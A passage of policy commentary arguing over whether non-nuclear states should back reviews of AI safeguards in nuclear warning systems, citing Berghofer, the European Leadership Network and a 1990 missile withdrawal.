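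Berghofer concedes that the fear is "not unfounded", but argues that the nuclear powers should have to explain how they keep their weapons safe for as long as they have them, and that a state can reduce risks and disarm at the same time. The European Leadership Network adds that disarmament negotiations are blocked and the danger from AI is immediate. A false warning could kill people in countries that have never had nuclear weapons, and they would benefit if a nuclear power repaired its warning system, whatever its motives.

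The reply is convincing about safety but weaker about politics. There is little sign that any nuclear-armed government would reduce its arsenal if it stopped working on safeguards, so opposing reviews is unlikely to speed up disarmament. But diplomats have limited time, and a government under pressure to disarm will prefer to talk about something easier. New Zealand's delegate noted in 2025 that the nuclear-weapon states had engaged more on transparency, but that there was still no evidence of new steps to disclose information about their weapons.

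Non-nuclear states could support reviews without accepting them as a form of disarmament. They could ask the nuclear powers to report on AI safeguards separately from warhead numbers, so that progress on one would not hide a lack of progress on the other. They could also ask whether reviewers had the authority to recommend removing a weapon from service. Safety concerns have occasionally led to such removals. In 1990 the directors of the American weapons laboratories warned about how the warhead of a short-range bomber missile might behave in a fire. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had the missiles taken off the alert bombers, and the Air Force later retired them.
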